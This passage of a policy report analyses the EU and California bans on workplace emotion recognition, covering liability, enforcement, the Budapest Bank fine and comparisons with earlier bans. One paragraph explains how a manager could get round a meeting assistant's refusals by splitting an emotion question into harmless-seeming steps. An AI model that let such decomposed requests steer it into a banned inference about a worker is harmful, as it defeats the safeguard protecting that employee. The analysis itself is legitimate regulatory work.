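According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the code also binds customers who use certain other companies' models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so they can't escape the emotion clause by switching to one of those models.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention emotions. It forbids users to break the law (including the EU ban), to track or monitor people without their consent, or to use biometrics without consent where the law requires it. An office manager who read this could conclude that she may ask Gemini about her team's moods if the team agrees. The Commission wants providers that can't see where their systems are used to exclude forbidden uses explicitly, and a general instruction to obey the law barely does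 that.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both state that the companies monitor for violations and can cut off customers who commit them, but neither explains how the company would recognise emotion inference in the workplace. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini service for software developers, is more detailed. Automated systems scan for violations such as hate speech, harassment, and sexually explicit or dangerous content, and staff may review a project that repeatedly looks suspicious. Google keeps prompts, the context sent with them and the model's output for 55 days for this purpose.

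A scan of this kind would probably miss a question like "Who sounded unhappy in this recording?", because the wording is inoffensive and a podcast editor or a family therapist might ask it too. To spot a breach, the provider would need to know that the voices belong to the user's employees and that no medical or safety reason applies. It could search for clues such as "my team" or "performance review", but a search broad enough to find most breaches would come close to the general monitoring that the Commission rules out.

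The remaining option is to rely on reports. Microsoft asks customers who suspect abuse to report it through its portal and include evidence, such as the information the service returned. In an office, the manager who asked the question is most likely to have that evidence. Her staff may know that the software transcribes their meetings but not what else she asks it.

### A meeting assistant, step by step

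Suppose a model company sells access to a general-purpose model that accepts audio. A software firm builds a meeting assistant with it and sells the assistant to employers for transcription and summaries. An engineering company in Lyon uses the assistant on all its video calls. After a tense project meeting, a manager types "Who sounded unhappy?", and the assistant replies that Karim sounded frustrated whenever the deadline came up.

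Who has broken the EU ban depends on what brings a system within it:

- On the purpose reading, the system must have been given the purpose of inferring emotions.
- On the capability reading, it is enough that the system can infer them.
- On the use reading, somebody must actually have used it to infer them.

| Step | Purpose reading | Capability reading | Use reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model company releases its model | Nobody | The model company, if its product counts as a system for workplaces | Nobody |
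| The software firm sells the assistant to employers | Nobody | The software firm | Nobody |
| The employer turns it on and it transcribes | Nobody | The employer, if capability also matters after release | Nobody |
| The manager asks and the assistant answers from the audio | Nobody if only the provider's stated purpose counts; the employer if the manager's aim counts | The employer | The employer |

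None of the three readings works well alone. If only the provider's stated purpose counted, an employer could legally use a product sold for transcription to read its workers' emotions. The capability reading would make most modern office software illegal, even if no one had misused it. The use reading would leave providers with no responsibility, even though Article 5 also bans placing such a system on the market.

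The best interpretation combines them, making a provider responsible for the purpose it gives a system and for reasonably likely misuse, and a deployer responsible for what it does with the system. This fits the Commission's paragraphs on general-purpose systems, but it requires reading the footnote on capability narrowly. The footnote could still cover a product with a built-in emotion function that its buyers have not yet used.

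On that interpretation, the engineering company broke the ban when its manager got her answer. She was working on its behalf, so the Act treats her question as the company's use. A single question might not lead to a large fine, but Article 5 does not set a minimum number of inferences.

The case is harder if the manager uploads the recording to her own chatbot account. The Act's exemption for personal use would not help her, since she is asking about her staff as part of her job. But her employer could say that it never deployed the chatbot and did not know about the question.

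The software firm is in a weaker position than the model company. The Commission is lenient towards providers that cannot see the setting in which their systems are used, but this firm knows that its customers are employers and that most of the voices belong to their staff. It can also foresee that managers will ask about moods. A sentence in its terms is therefore probably not enough when it could easily do more, such as having the assistant decline questions about how people felt.

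Refusals would stop only the most direct questions. The manager could ask who raised their voice, which the assistant may lawfully report because a raised voice is an obvious expression. She could then ask what might make a person raise their voice in a discussion about deadlines. Each answer looks harmless, but together they would lead her to the same conclusion about Karim.

The firm could instead delete the audio after transcription and give the assistant only the text. On the Commission's reading, the ban would then no longer apply, because words are not biometric data. The assistant might still describe Karim to the manager as frustrated, based on what he said. She could not tell from the answer whether the assistant had analysed his voice, and so whether she had broken the law.

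The model company can do less, but it should have an explicit clause against emotion inference at work and respond if someone reports the assistant. It may also have a defence that the software firm lacks. Article 5's bans apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. A company that supplies only the model can argue that the software firm is the provider of the system. A company that also sells its own chatbot cannot make this argument.

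The manager may ask only for a summary, and the assistant may add that Karim seemed frustrated. This is the most incidental case, because neither the companies nor the manager wanted an emotion inference. Under the purpose reading, there would be no breach. Under the use reading, it is doubtful whether the employer used the system "to infer emotions" when it only wanted a summary.

The Commission's standard for providers fits this case better because it also covers systems that are reasonably likely to "behave" in a forbidden way. The software firm can test for this by running a few hundred recorded meetings through the assistant and counting how often the summaries describe someone's feelings. If they often do, the firm should change the product. An employer that notices such remarks and keeps the feature on because managers find them useful can no longer call them accidental.

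California's AB 1883, which should apply from 2027, binds only employers, so neither the software firm nor the model company would be responsible. The employer would probably be in breach if the assistant named Karim, whether it had used his voice or only the transcript, because the law also covers inferences made without biometric data. If the assistant made an unrequested remark in a summary, the outcome could depend on how the word "for" in the law is read, since the employer used the tool for summaries and the AI inferred an emotional state anyway.

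## Who can detect a breach, and what has enforcement shown?

When a manager asks a meeting assistant who sounded unhappy, the colleague it names will probably never know. Officials can act only on breaches that they discover or that someone reports, and neither ban gives workers an easy way to check what their employer's software infers.

### Who enforces the bans

In the EU, each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale obey the law. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same for the EU's own institutions. These bodies have been able to enforce the bans only since 2 August 2025, six months after the bans began to apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the Commission's Guidelines had become available in all the EU's official languages four days earlier.

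Governments have assigned enforcement of the emotion recognition ban to different kinds of bodies. France chose its data protection authority, the CNIL. According to its guide, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) enforces this ban and four others, while the data protection authority handles two.

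An Irish bill of February 2026 would have the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears workers' disputes with employers, enforce the ban in employment. It would also make the Central Bank responsible for prohibited practices in the financial services it regulates, so either body might claim a case about a bank's call-centre staff. A different body would presumably handle a case about a school that scored its pupils' emotions. The bill would give "certain parts" of the bans to the data protection authority, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it doesn't specify which.

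Anyone can complain to these authorities, including people the system did not affect. A union could therefore report an employer without naming a worker, and a vendor that had removed emotion scores from its product could report a rival that kept them.

The European Commission has separate powers over companies that make general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to them and fine the companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers would do little about an engineering firm in Lyon that misuses its meeting assistant.

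California's AB 1883 belongs to the Labor Code, which the state's Labor Commissioner generally enforces. Because Bryan removed workers' right to sue from the bill, an employee who suspects a breach would have to persuade officials to act.

### Scores that nobody sees

A call-centre agent knows her employer records her calls, but she can't tell whether software later turns the recording into a transcript, a measure of volume or an anger score. An anger score may go only to her manager, or it may stay inside the vendor's system and affect which calls she receives.

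Some systems are visible to the people they monitor. In its comments to the Dutch authority, EPIC describes a Paris business school that in 2017 monitored online students' eyes and facial expressions to measure their attention. When the software inferred that a student had stopped paying attention, it notified both the student and the professor. Each alert gave the student something to complain about. If the software had alerted only the professor, it would have made the same inferences, but the students might never have noticed.

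EPIC adds that people often don't know an automated system has assessed them, especially when schools screen students or employers screen applicants.

In the EU, a worker can also use her right under the GDPR to request a copy of the personal data her employer holds about her. The copy will show the score if the employer stores it under her name and answers honestly, but not if the software deletes it immediately after use. Quick deletion usually protects privacy, but here it also removes the evidence.

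Managers, IT staff and the vendor's engineers are best placed to notice a breach. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but a manager who finds the emotion scores useful has little reason to report the system. She may also not realise that the product is illegal if the vendor calls it a coaching tool.

An inspector can ask for the software's raw output and check whether it contains a field for frustration that the dashboard hides. She can also play the software two recordings of the same words, one calm and one furious, and see which numbers change. A general-purpose chatbot may have no such field, so she would need a record of what managers typed. The chatbot's provider may have that record, but providers that monitor for misuse rarely know whose voices are on a recording.

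All of this requires an inspector with a reason to visit. The Act's disclosure rule won't provide one, because an employer that told its staff it was reading their emotions would be admitting a breach. A vendor that claims to sell something other than emotion recognition will also tell its customers that they don't have to give notice.

### Enforcement since February 2025

About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced enforcement or other regulatory action under any of the Article 5 bans, including the one on emotion inference.

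In September 2026, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. Telemarketers are plausible buyers of software that scores agents' voices, but the inspections may not have tested the ban on emotion recognition. The agency also enforces the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which fit telemarketing at least as well.

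Other enforcement has concentrated on more visible problems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the EU's rules. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that when the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms. Anyone can find a nudification app by searching an app store and see from its pictures what it does, but an official can't find an employer's anger scores that way.

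As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or an order under the emotion recognition ban, and no national court appears to have asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret it. Few companies may be breaking the ban, and MorphCast's temporary withdrawal from the European market suggests that at least some vendors took it seriously. But companies may also be breaking it unnoticed, or new authorities may not have finished their first cases. The lack of fines is therefore poor evidence that the ban works.

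### The Budapest Bank case

The nearest precedent comes from data protection law. On 8 February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority (NAIH) fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse the emotions in its customer service calls. The authority found out by accident during another procedure and opened its own investigation in 2021, according to a summary it supplied, which the EDPB published as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

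The bank recorded every customer service call, and each night the software analysed the new recordings for keywords, silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. It then estimated the caller's emotional state and ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied. Employees chose from the list whom to ring back. The system kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

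*Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, an account by the law firm CMS, reports that the bank also used the analysis to rate the quality of its employees' work. The AI Act would now forbid the bank from scoring employees' emotions from their voices.

The bank's defence failed on nearly every point:

- It said that the system stored no identifiable personal data. The authority found that each call had a unique number that could lead back to the customer.
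- It had not told callers about the analysis. According to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), the bank explained that this would have made the introductions to calls too long. Callers also had no technical means of objecting.
- Its impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for dangerous processing, recognised a high risk but proposed no real way of reducing it.
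- The same assessment denied that the system made automated decisions. The authority disagreed, because the ranking influenced the employees who decided whom to ring.

Lewis Silkin questions the last finding because the GDPR's rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a person made the final choice. The objection is reasonable, but the case did not depend on this point.

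The authority also found that the software predicted emotions poorly and was therefore unsuitable for the bank's purpose. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) reports the authority's view that companies may use AI to assess emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients. The AI Act later adopted a similar medical exemption. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority asked for a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position.

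The fine was 250 million forints, or about €650,000. In 2025, CMS still listed it as Hungary's highest data protection fine. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the other processing only if it complied with the GDPR. It also told the bank to limit its analysis of employees' data to what was necessary and to inform them properly.

Lawyers read the order differently. Lewis Silkin understood it to let the bank resume if it produced a proper assessment and a valid legal basis, while CMS stresses that the authority did not declare AI analysis of calls itself unlawful. A better-prepared bank might have kept much of its system, perhaps by asking callers for consent. Under a categorical prohibition, it would have had to stop scoring staff even with better paperwork.

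The case is encouraging for regulators because the authority won without having to decide what an emotion is. It is less encouraging about detection. The investigation covered more than three years of calls, and the authority could examine the system partly because the bank had kept documents and stored the system's results.

### The Dutch consultation

An authority that finds a suspicious system still has to decide whether the ban covers it. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the public about this before the ban applied. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the use of AI systems for emotion recognition*, the consultation ran from 31 October to 17 December 2024, and the answers would inform guidelines for interpreting and supervising the ban.

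The authority set out its own broad reading at the start, according to DataGuidance. Respondents included EPIC and a group of nine organisations, whose joint letter is Amnesty International's *Oproep tot input AI-systemen voor emotieherkenning op de werkplek* (2024). The authority published a summary of the responses on 20 February 2025 (PONT Data&Privacy, *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition*, 2025).

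According to BABL AI, an audit firm, respondents thought the law defined "emotions", "intentions" and "physical states" too vaguely. They could not tell whether the ban covered software that reads fatigue or stress in employees' faces. They also found the two legal definitions of biometric data confusing, and asked how the rules treat measurements such as heart rate and pupil dilation.

Recital 18 and the Guidelines answer some of these questions, but stress remains difficult. An inspector who found a "stress" score in an insurer's software would face the same problem as the respondents.

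BABL AI also reports that respondents found the Commission's Guidelines too imprecise. The consultation closed seven weeks before the Commission published them, so this criticism may have come from the authority or from later comments.

EPIC raised the separate problem of who should answer for a violation. If the vendor, the employer and others can each blame someone else, a victim may struggle to get a remedy. The AI Act partly addresses this by dividing responsibilities between providers and deployers, but a worker who complains may not know which company made the software.

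The Dutch authority planned to work with other European regulators on interpreting the ban. In July 2025 it warned about emotion recognition in customer service, smartwatches and language models, according to MLex. Most of those uses fall outside the ban, so the authority evidently still saw problems with the technology beyond work and schools.

### What a breach could cost

The maximum EU fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. Other breaches carry lower maximum fines. For example, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI-generated content.

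California's penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a company with a turnover of €800 million scores the voices of 400 call-centre agents for a year. In Rotterdam, its maximum fine would be 7% of €800 million, or €56 million. In Sacramento, the result would depend on how officials or a court counted the violations:

| What counts as one violation | Violations in the year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
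| The company's use of the software | 1 | $500 |
| Each agent | 400 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in each two-week pay period | 10,400 | $5.2 million |
| Each agent on each of 250 working days | 100,000 | $50 million |
| Each scored call, at 50 calls per agent per day | 5,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

Depending on how violations are counted, the penalty ranges from trivial to so large that no court would be likely to impose it. Counting each agent seems natural, because the law forbids using the tools "on employees". Counting pay periods also has a precedent, since California's Private Attorneys General Act sets its default penalty that way. The employer would be better off if violations were counted by agent, and its lawyers would argue for that.

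The European figure is a maximum, and authorities must consider factors such as the breach's seriousness and duration when setting a fine. The maximum GDPR fine for Budapest Bank was at least €20 million, so the actual fine was at most about 3% of that. The same share of €56 million would be about €1.8 million. We can't predict from one case what another regulator will do under another law, but €1.8 million is a more realistic figure than the maximum.

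The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the fine. If an authority discovered one such employer in 50, the company in Rotterdam could expect to lose about €36,000. In Sacramento, counting each agent once, it could expect to lose $4,000, or $10 for each agent it scored. The one-in-50 figure is an assumption, and a company would also worry about its reputation. The ban would deter employers more if authorities found more breaches, even without higher fines.

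For small and medium-sized companies in the EU, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts, so an emotion-recognition start-up with a turnover of €10 million faces a fine of at most €700,000. Relative to likely cash reserves, that would still be a far heavier fine than €56 million would be for the company in the example.

### The postponed high-risk duties

The high-risk duties for companies outside the ban were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which includes emotion recognition at point 1(c). It did so partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

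Until then, a product that an authority places outside the ban faces few duties under the Act. The GDPR would still apply to a bank that scored only its callers, as Budapest Bank did for its call-back list, and the Act would require the bank to give them the notice that Budapest Bank thought too long. On the Commission's reading, the Act doesn't yet require even that notice for a tool that judges staff from transcripts.

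The delay gives vendors more reason to argue that their systems fall outside the ban. A vendor that succeeds would otherwise have had to pay for testing, documentation and human oversight, but for now it avoids most of that cost.

The delay also makes breaches harder to detect. The high-risk rules will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The rules also include duties to register systems and keep logs, which would let a union search the EU database for products that read emotions and an inspector compare a product's registered purpose with the scores in its logs. Both checks would help find companies that had wrongly placed themselves outside the ban, but neither is possible yet.

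Some products may avoid the duties for longer. Under the Act's transitional rules, high-risk systems sold before the duties begin generally have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells a customer-scoring product in November 2027 and leaves its design largely alone could therefore keep it outside the high-risk rules after the duties begin. The transitional rules don't exempt banned systems, whatever their age.

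## Have earlier bans on technologies and substances met the same problems?

No published fine or court ruling yet shows how the emotion-recognition bans work in practice, so the best evidence comes from older bans. Starting in 2019, San Francisco and other American cities banned their own police and agencies from using facial recognition. In 2016, the United Kingdom banned the supply of almost any substance that alters the mind. Legal scholars had described most of the resulting problems long before these bans.

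### Why general rules misfire

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) uses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, now the standard example in legal philosophy, to argue that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people can reasonably disagree about roller skates or a toy car. Hart still thought rules were useful. According to Pomona College's notes on the article, he accused sceptics of exaggerating the problem, since most laws are clear in most cases. Under the EU ban, a program that labels a cashier "angry" from her face falls in the core, while one that reports "low attention" falls in the penumbra.

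The American scholar Lon Fuller replied that a rule can be unclear even in its core cases. He imagined a working military truck that serves as a war memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without knowing the rule's purpose (Schauer, 2008, *Vehicles in the Park*).

Frederick Schauer's theory explains why a rule might apply to the truck anyway. A restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to annoy diners also keeps out the quiet ones, so its rule is over-inclusive. If the waiter admitted every quiet dog, he would be judging each case on its merits and the rule would make no difference. Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that this rigidity has a purpose, because rules determine who gets to decide. The restaurant's owner has made the decision so that the waiter doesn't have to. In the same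 way, EU lawmakers did not leave each employer to judge whether its own anger scores are harmless.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, asked when it is worth deciding in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, which lawmakers fill with content before people act, from standards, which courts fill with content afterwards. "Do not exceed 90 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A rule costs more to write, but drivers, police and judges can apply it more cheaply. It therefore pays off if enough cases arise:

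break-even number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule / saving per case

If a rule cost €2 million more to draft than a standard but saved everyone involved a total of €10,000 each time it applied, the savings would cover the extra drafting cost after 200 cases. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question. A rule can be crude or detailed, so it may give wrong results because it is crude, rather than because lawmakers fixed its content in advance.

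Article 5 mixes the two types. Lawmakers fixed the meaning of "workplace" and "emotions" in advance, but authorities will decide much of what "medical or safety reasons" means only when they judge particular employers.

In 1991, Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described "creative compliance", in which someone obeys the letter of a law but defeats its aim. Unlike these theories, their account deals mainly with people who study a rule in order to get round it. Suppose a law requires a company to publish the debts of any firm in which it owns more than half the shares. A company that wants to hide a loan can move it to a firm in which it owns exactly half, and sign a separate contract that lets it run that firm.

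The tactic is hard to punish because the company has broken no rule. *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, a case study of tax avoidance, cites McBarnet and Whelan on how elusive the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion can be. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) argues for changing attitudes to compliance as well as the law, because skilled advisers can work around new wording too.

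### San Francisco's phones

San Francisco was the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. Its ordinance, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), defined the technology as a process that "assists in identifying or verifying an individual" from the person's face. The ordinance forbade city departments to obtain, retain, access or use the technology or any information obtained from it. The ban took effect on 15 July 2019 (San Francisco Administrative Code).

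City staff then listed the technology that their departments already owned and found a lot of facial recognition, much of it on their phones. An iPhone verifies an individual when it unlocks by recognizing its owner's face. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) cites a Wired report in which an aide to one of the supervisors said that the city's iPhones were therefore illegal even with the feature turned off.

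The ordinance exempted ordinary phones from its wider rules on surveillance technology. But the ban on facial recognition applied "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so the exemption did not apply to the ban.

The wording clearly covered the phones, so this was not one of Hart's doubtful cases. The problem was that nobody had wanted it to cover them. Fuller might have said that a ban on surveillance obviously did not concern a clerk's phone, but the city did not rely on that argument, and on 17 December 2019 the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to change the text.

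San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) allows a department to possess a product with built-in facial recognition if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer installed the feature as standard, and the department needs the product's other functions for essential work.
- The department did not acquire the product for its facial recognition.
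- Nobody can delete the feature from the product.
- The department does not use it.

Before buying such a product, the department must record in writing that it does not want the product for facial recognition, and the city's purchasing officer must record that no version without the feature is available. Each year the department must certify that it has complied and post the certificate on its website.

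| Situation | Original text | Text since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk's phone has face unlock, switched off | Illegal | Legal if the conditions hold |
| The clerk unlocks the phone with her face | Illegal | Still illegal |
| A police officer asks another force to run a face search | Illegal | Illegal according to the police department, though the new wording leaves room for argument |
| Another force sends a match that nobody requested | Legal if the department logs it | Legal if the department logs it |

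California's legislators similarly replaced "is capable of" with "for" in AB 1883, but they did not require paperwork that would let outsiders check how employers use such products. Workers also cannot sue under AB 1883, whereas people affected by a breach of San Francisco's law can sue if the city fails to correct it within 30 days of written notice.

### Searches on another force's computer

Some police officers got around bans on facial recognition by asking colleagues elsewhere to run the searches. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the city's ban began. Two officers sent requests to a regional intelligence centre in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked police in neighbouring Daly City to identify a stabbing suspect. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said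 the requests broke the ordinance and the department had not authorised them, but the city imposed no consequences on the department.

The December 2019 amendment, which the supervisors passed to fix a problem with phones, may have given the officers a defence. It limits the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and to information obtained from it. Read literally, those words do not cover a result from Daly City's software. The better reading is that officers still may not request such results, because the ordinance keeps an exception for outside results that arrive without a request. That exception would have almost no purpose if outside results were always legal.

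The exception may also encourage officers to avoid asking for searches outright. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, said he had seen evidence that police sent "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' photographs to other forces, which might then run the searches and send back any match. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

Austin's city council had tried to close this route in 2020 by forbidding staff to use "information obtained" from facial recognition unless the city manager approved an exception for imminent danger. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers still received at least 13 results from the police in Leander, a suburb with access to Clearview AI, a search tool built on billions of images from social media and other websites. MacMillan found at least six explicit requests, and at least seven other cases in which it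 was unclear whether anyone in Austin had asked. Clearview's limits on exporting results made little difference, because a Leander officer sometimes pasted the images into emails.

Massachusetts offers better examples of creative compliance than Austin and San Francisco, where officers who asked for searches appear to have broken the rules. In The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021), a police spokesman in Easthampton said the city's ban still allowed facial recognition evidence from other law enforcement agencies, but not from businesses. Northampton's police chief said police there could use results from both. In Boston, the policy director for the councillor who wrote the ban confirmed that police might have access through other agencies.

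Private companies can supply results as well. In New Orleans, police received facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The city had repealed its outright ban in 2022 but still restricted the technology. Shortly before The Washington Post exposed the practice, the police said they would suspend it, but Stanley (2026) reports in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an American Civil Liberties Union article, that it continued.

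### What the city bans changed

San Francisco's police began a 90-day trial of a system for searching mugshots by face in January 2019. They turned off access when the trial ended but dismantled the servers only once the ban took effect, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019). The ban probably led them to dismantle the servers, because they otherwise had little reason to take apart equipment they might want again.

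The five searches are also weak evidence that the ban worked. A police force with its own system would probably have run far more than five in about three years. But the figure includes only the requests the department disclosed in its own report, and nobody has published an estimate of how many searches it would have made without the ban. Austin's 13 results are also a minimum, because they come from documents the Post obtained.

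Political support for US city bans on facial recognition did not last. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but no new ones in 2022 or 2023.

Under these bans, as under the emotion-recognition bans, ordinary products come with the forbidden feature built in, and someone outside the organisation can supply the forbidden result. An employer could copy the police by sending recordings of its call-centre agents to a consultancy that scores them for anger and returns a ranked list.

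This would probably fail in the EU, because the AI Act's ban depends on whose emotions the system reads and binds others besides the employer. The Act also applies to foreign companies when the output of their systems is used in the EU. In California, AB 1883 binds only employers, so the employer could argue that it was the consultancy that used the tool. A court might find that the consultancy was acting for the employer.

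But the comparison makes evasion by employers look easier to detect than it is. Reporters and campaigners learned about the police searches because public bodies have to disclose a lot. San Francisco's ordinance made the police list their requests in an annual report, and the Post obtained Austin's emails partly through public records requests. A private employer publishes no such report, and journalists cannot use public records requests to get its emails. If police concealed searches despite these duties, employers who have none can hide anger scores more easily.

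Facial recognition is also easier to define. Everyone agrees that it is meant to match a photograph to a name, and each match is either right or wrong. The cities did not have to decide whether their bans covered the inference of traits such as "professionalism".

### From a list of drugs to a definition by effect

The United Kingdom's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 lists the substances it prohibits. A chemist could change a listed molecule slightly and sell the result as a "legal high" until the government added it to the list. A vendor that scores "attitude" instead of "anger" tries to evade a ban on emotion recognition in a similar way, but without changing its product.

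Ministers proposed to stop this by defining banned substances by their effects. In 2015 the policing minister, Mike Penning, promised to end "the game of cat and mouse", according to Left Foot Forward's *Remember ministers said a blanket ban on anything psychoactive* (2018). The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act makes it a crime to produce or supply such a substance for its effects, or to possess it with intent to supply. Simple possession remains legal in most places, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017).

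That definition is broad enough to include coffee, so the Act needed exemptions. *No Laughing Matter* (Peters, 2017) lists exemptions for tobacco, caffeine, some food products, and medicinal products as defined in the Human Medicines Regulations. Sellers, who had looked for molecules missing from the old law's list, could now look for an exemption instead.

### Laughing gas and the medicines exemption

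Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is a painkiller and anaesthetic, but people also inhale it to get high, often at festivals, from small canisters made for whipping cream. Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* reports that in late August 2017, judges at Southwark and Taunton Crown Courts ruled that the gas was a medicinal product, which the Psychoactive Substances Act exempts, and the defendants were acquitted. Nobody disputed that the gas was psychoactive. The defence succeeded solely because of the exemption, according to Head of Legal's *Laughing gas and the Psychoactive Substances Act* (2017).

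Other defendants had already been convicted over the same gas, and Chemistry World described the result as a "legal lottery". The Home Office, the ministry responsible for drug law, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that a court would decide whether the exemption applied "based on the circumstances of each individual case" (*Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures*, 2017). In Kaplow's terms, that made the exemption a standard, so a festival trader could find out what it meant only by going to trial.

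Four defendants from other courts then asked the Court of Appeal to overturn their convictions. Two had been found guilty at trial and two had pleaded guilty, according to Howards Solicitors' *Drugs* (2017). All four argued that nitrous oxide is a medicine because it plainly benefits health, regardless of why it was made or the circumstances of its use (25 Bedford Row, *A Highlight of Recent Drugs Case Law*, 2018).

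The Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 1 November 2017 in *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017). It held that canisters designed and intended for food use, and not for a medical purpose, are not medicinal products, according to 25 Bedford Row's *Nitrous Oxide canisters for food use are not a "medicinal product"* (2017). The defendants had treated the exemption as covering the chemical, but the court looked at the particular product and what its maker had designed it for.

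Suppose a company sells doctors certified software that helps them screen patients' voices for depression, and sells the same software to a bank that wants to know which of its tellers are unhappy. Like the defendants in *Chapman*, the company could argue that the software is medical whoever buys it. The reasoning in *Chapman* would defeat that argument, because the software sold to the bank has no medical purpose. The wording of Article 5 also weakens it, since the exemption covers systems intended for medical or safety reasons, not medical technology as a class. British courts cannot bind the EU's Court of Justice, but it could easily adopt the same reasoning.

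The comparison is weaker once the software is in use, because an employer can turn lawful software to a forbidden use after buying it. A cream canister has a fixed design, so a court can judge its purpose from the object and its packaging.

Problems with nitrous oxide continued after the judgment. In March 2023 a government minister told the House of Lords that larger tanks were believed to have increased its use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nitrous Oxide Debate* (2023). Although the law already defined banned substances by their effect, the government still needed to add the gas to the 1971 Act's list that November, as a class C drug, which made possessing it for its effects a crime.

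### Did the British ban work?

The Act required the government to review it after 30 months. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) concluded that the Act appeared to have achieved most of its main aims. The clearest change was that shops stopped selling the substances. Police identified 332 retailers that had done so, and The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?* reports that 31 specialist "head shops" closed altogether.

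Shops largely stopped selling psychoactive substances openly, though there were few convictions. Police made 492 arrests in the first six months, but a minister told Parliament that there were 28 convictions in England and Wales in 2016 and seven people were jailed (Parallel Parliament, *Psychoactive Substances Debate*, 2018). Most shopkeepers seem to have stopped because the law had changed and anyone could see what they were selling. The acquittals over laughing gas do not seem to have brought the open trade back.

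Use fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs, according to the UN drugs office, UNODC. Deaths linked to the drugs fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017. The Act may have contributed to both changes, but comparing one year with the next can't separate its effect from other trends, and the Home Office was evaluating its own law.

The rest of the trade moved out of public view. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures* reports that street dealers sold the drugs at higher prices and potency, and that use of class A drugs, the most strictly controlled group, rose over the same period. Root's *Psychoactive drug use falls* (2018) reports that the Act may have had little effect on use in prisons. New substances also kept appearing. The drug reform charity Transform called these results an extensive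 failure in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) and noted that use had not fallen among children or homeless people.

Both verdicts can be right, because the ban worked best against shops and worst where buyers and sellers were already hidden or desperate. Companies that advertise emotion recognition to employers resemble the shops, because they have websites, customers and reputations to lose. MorphCast, for example, withdrew from Europe for a time though no one had fined it. An employer that quietly scores its own staff is more like a street dealer, because its activity is hidden.

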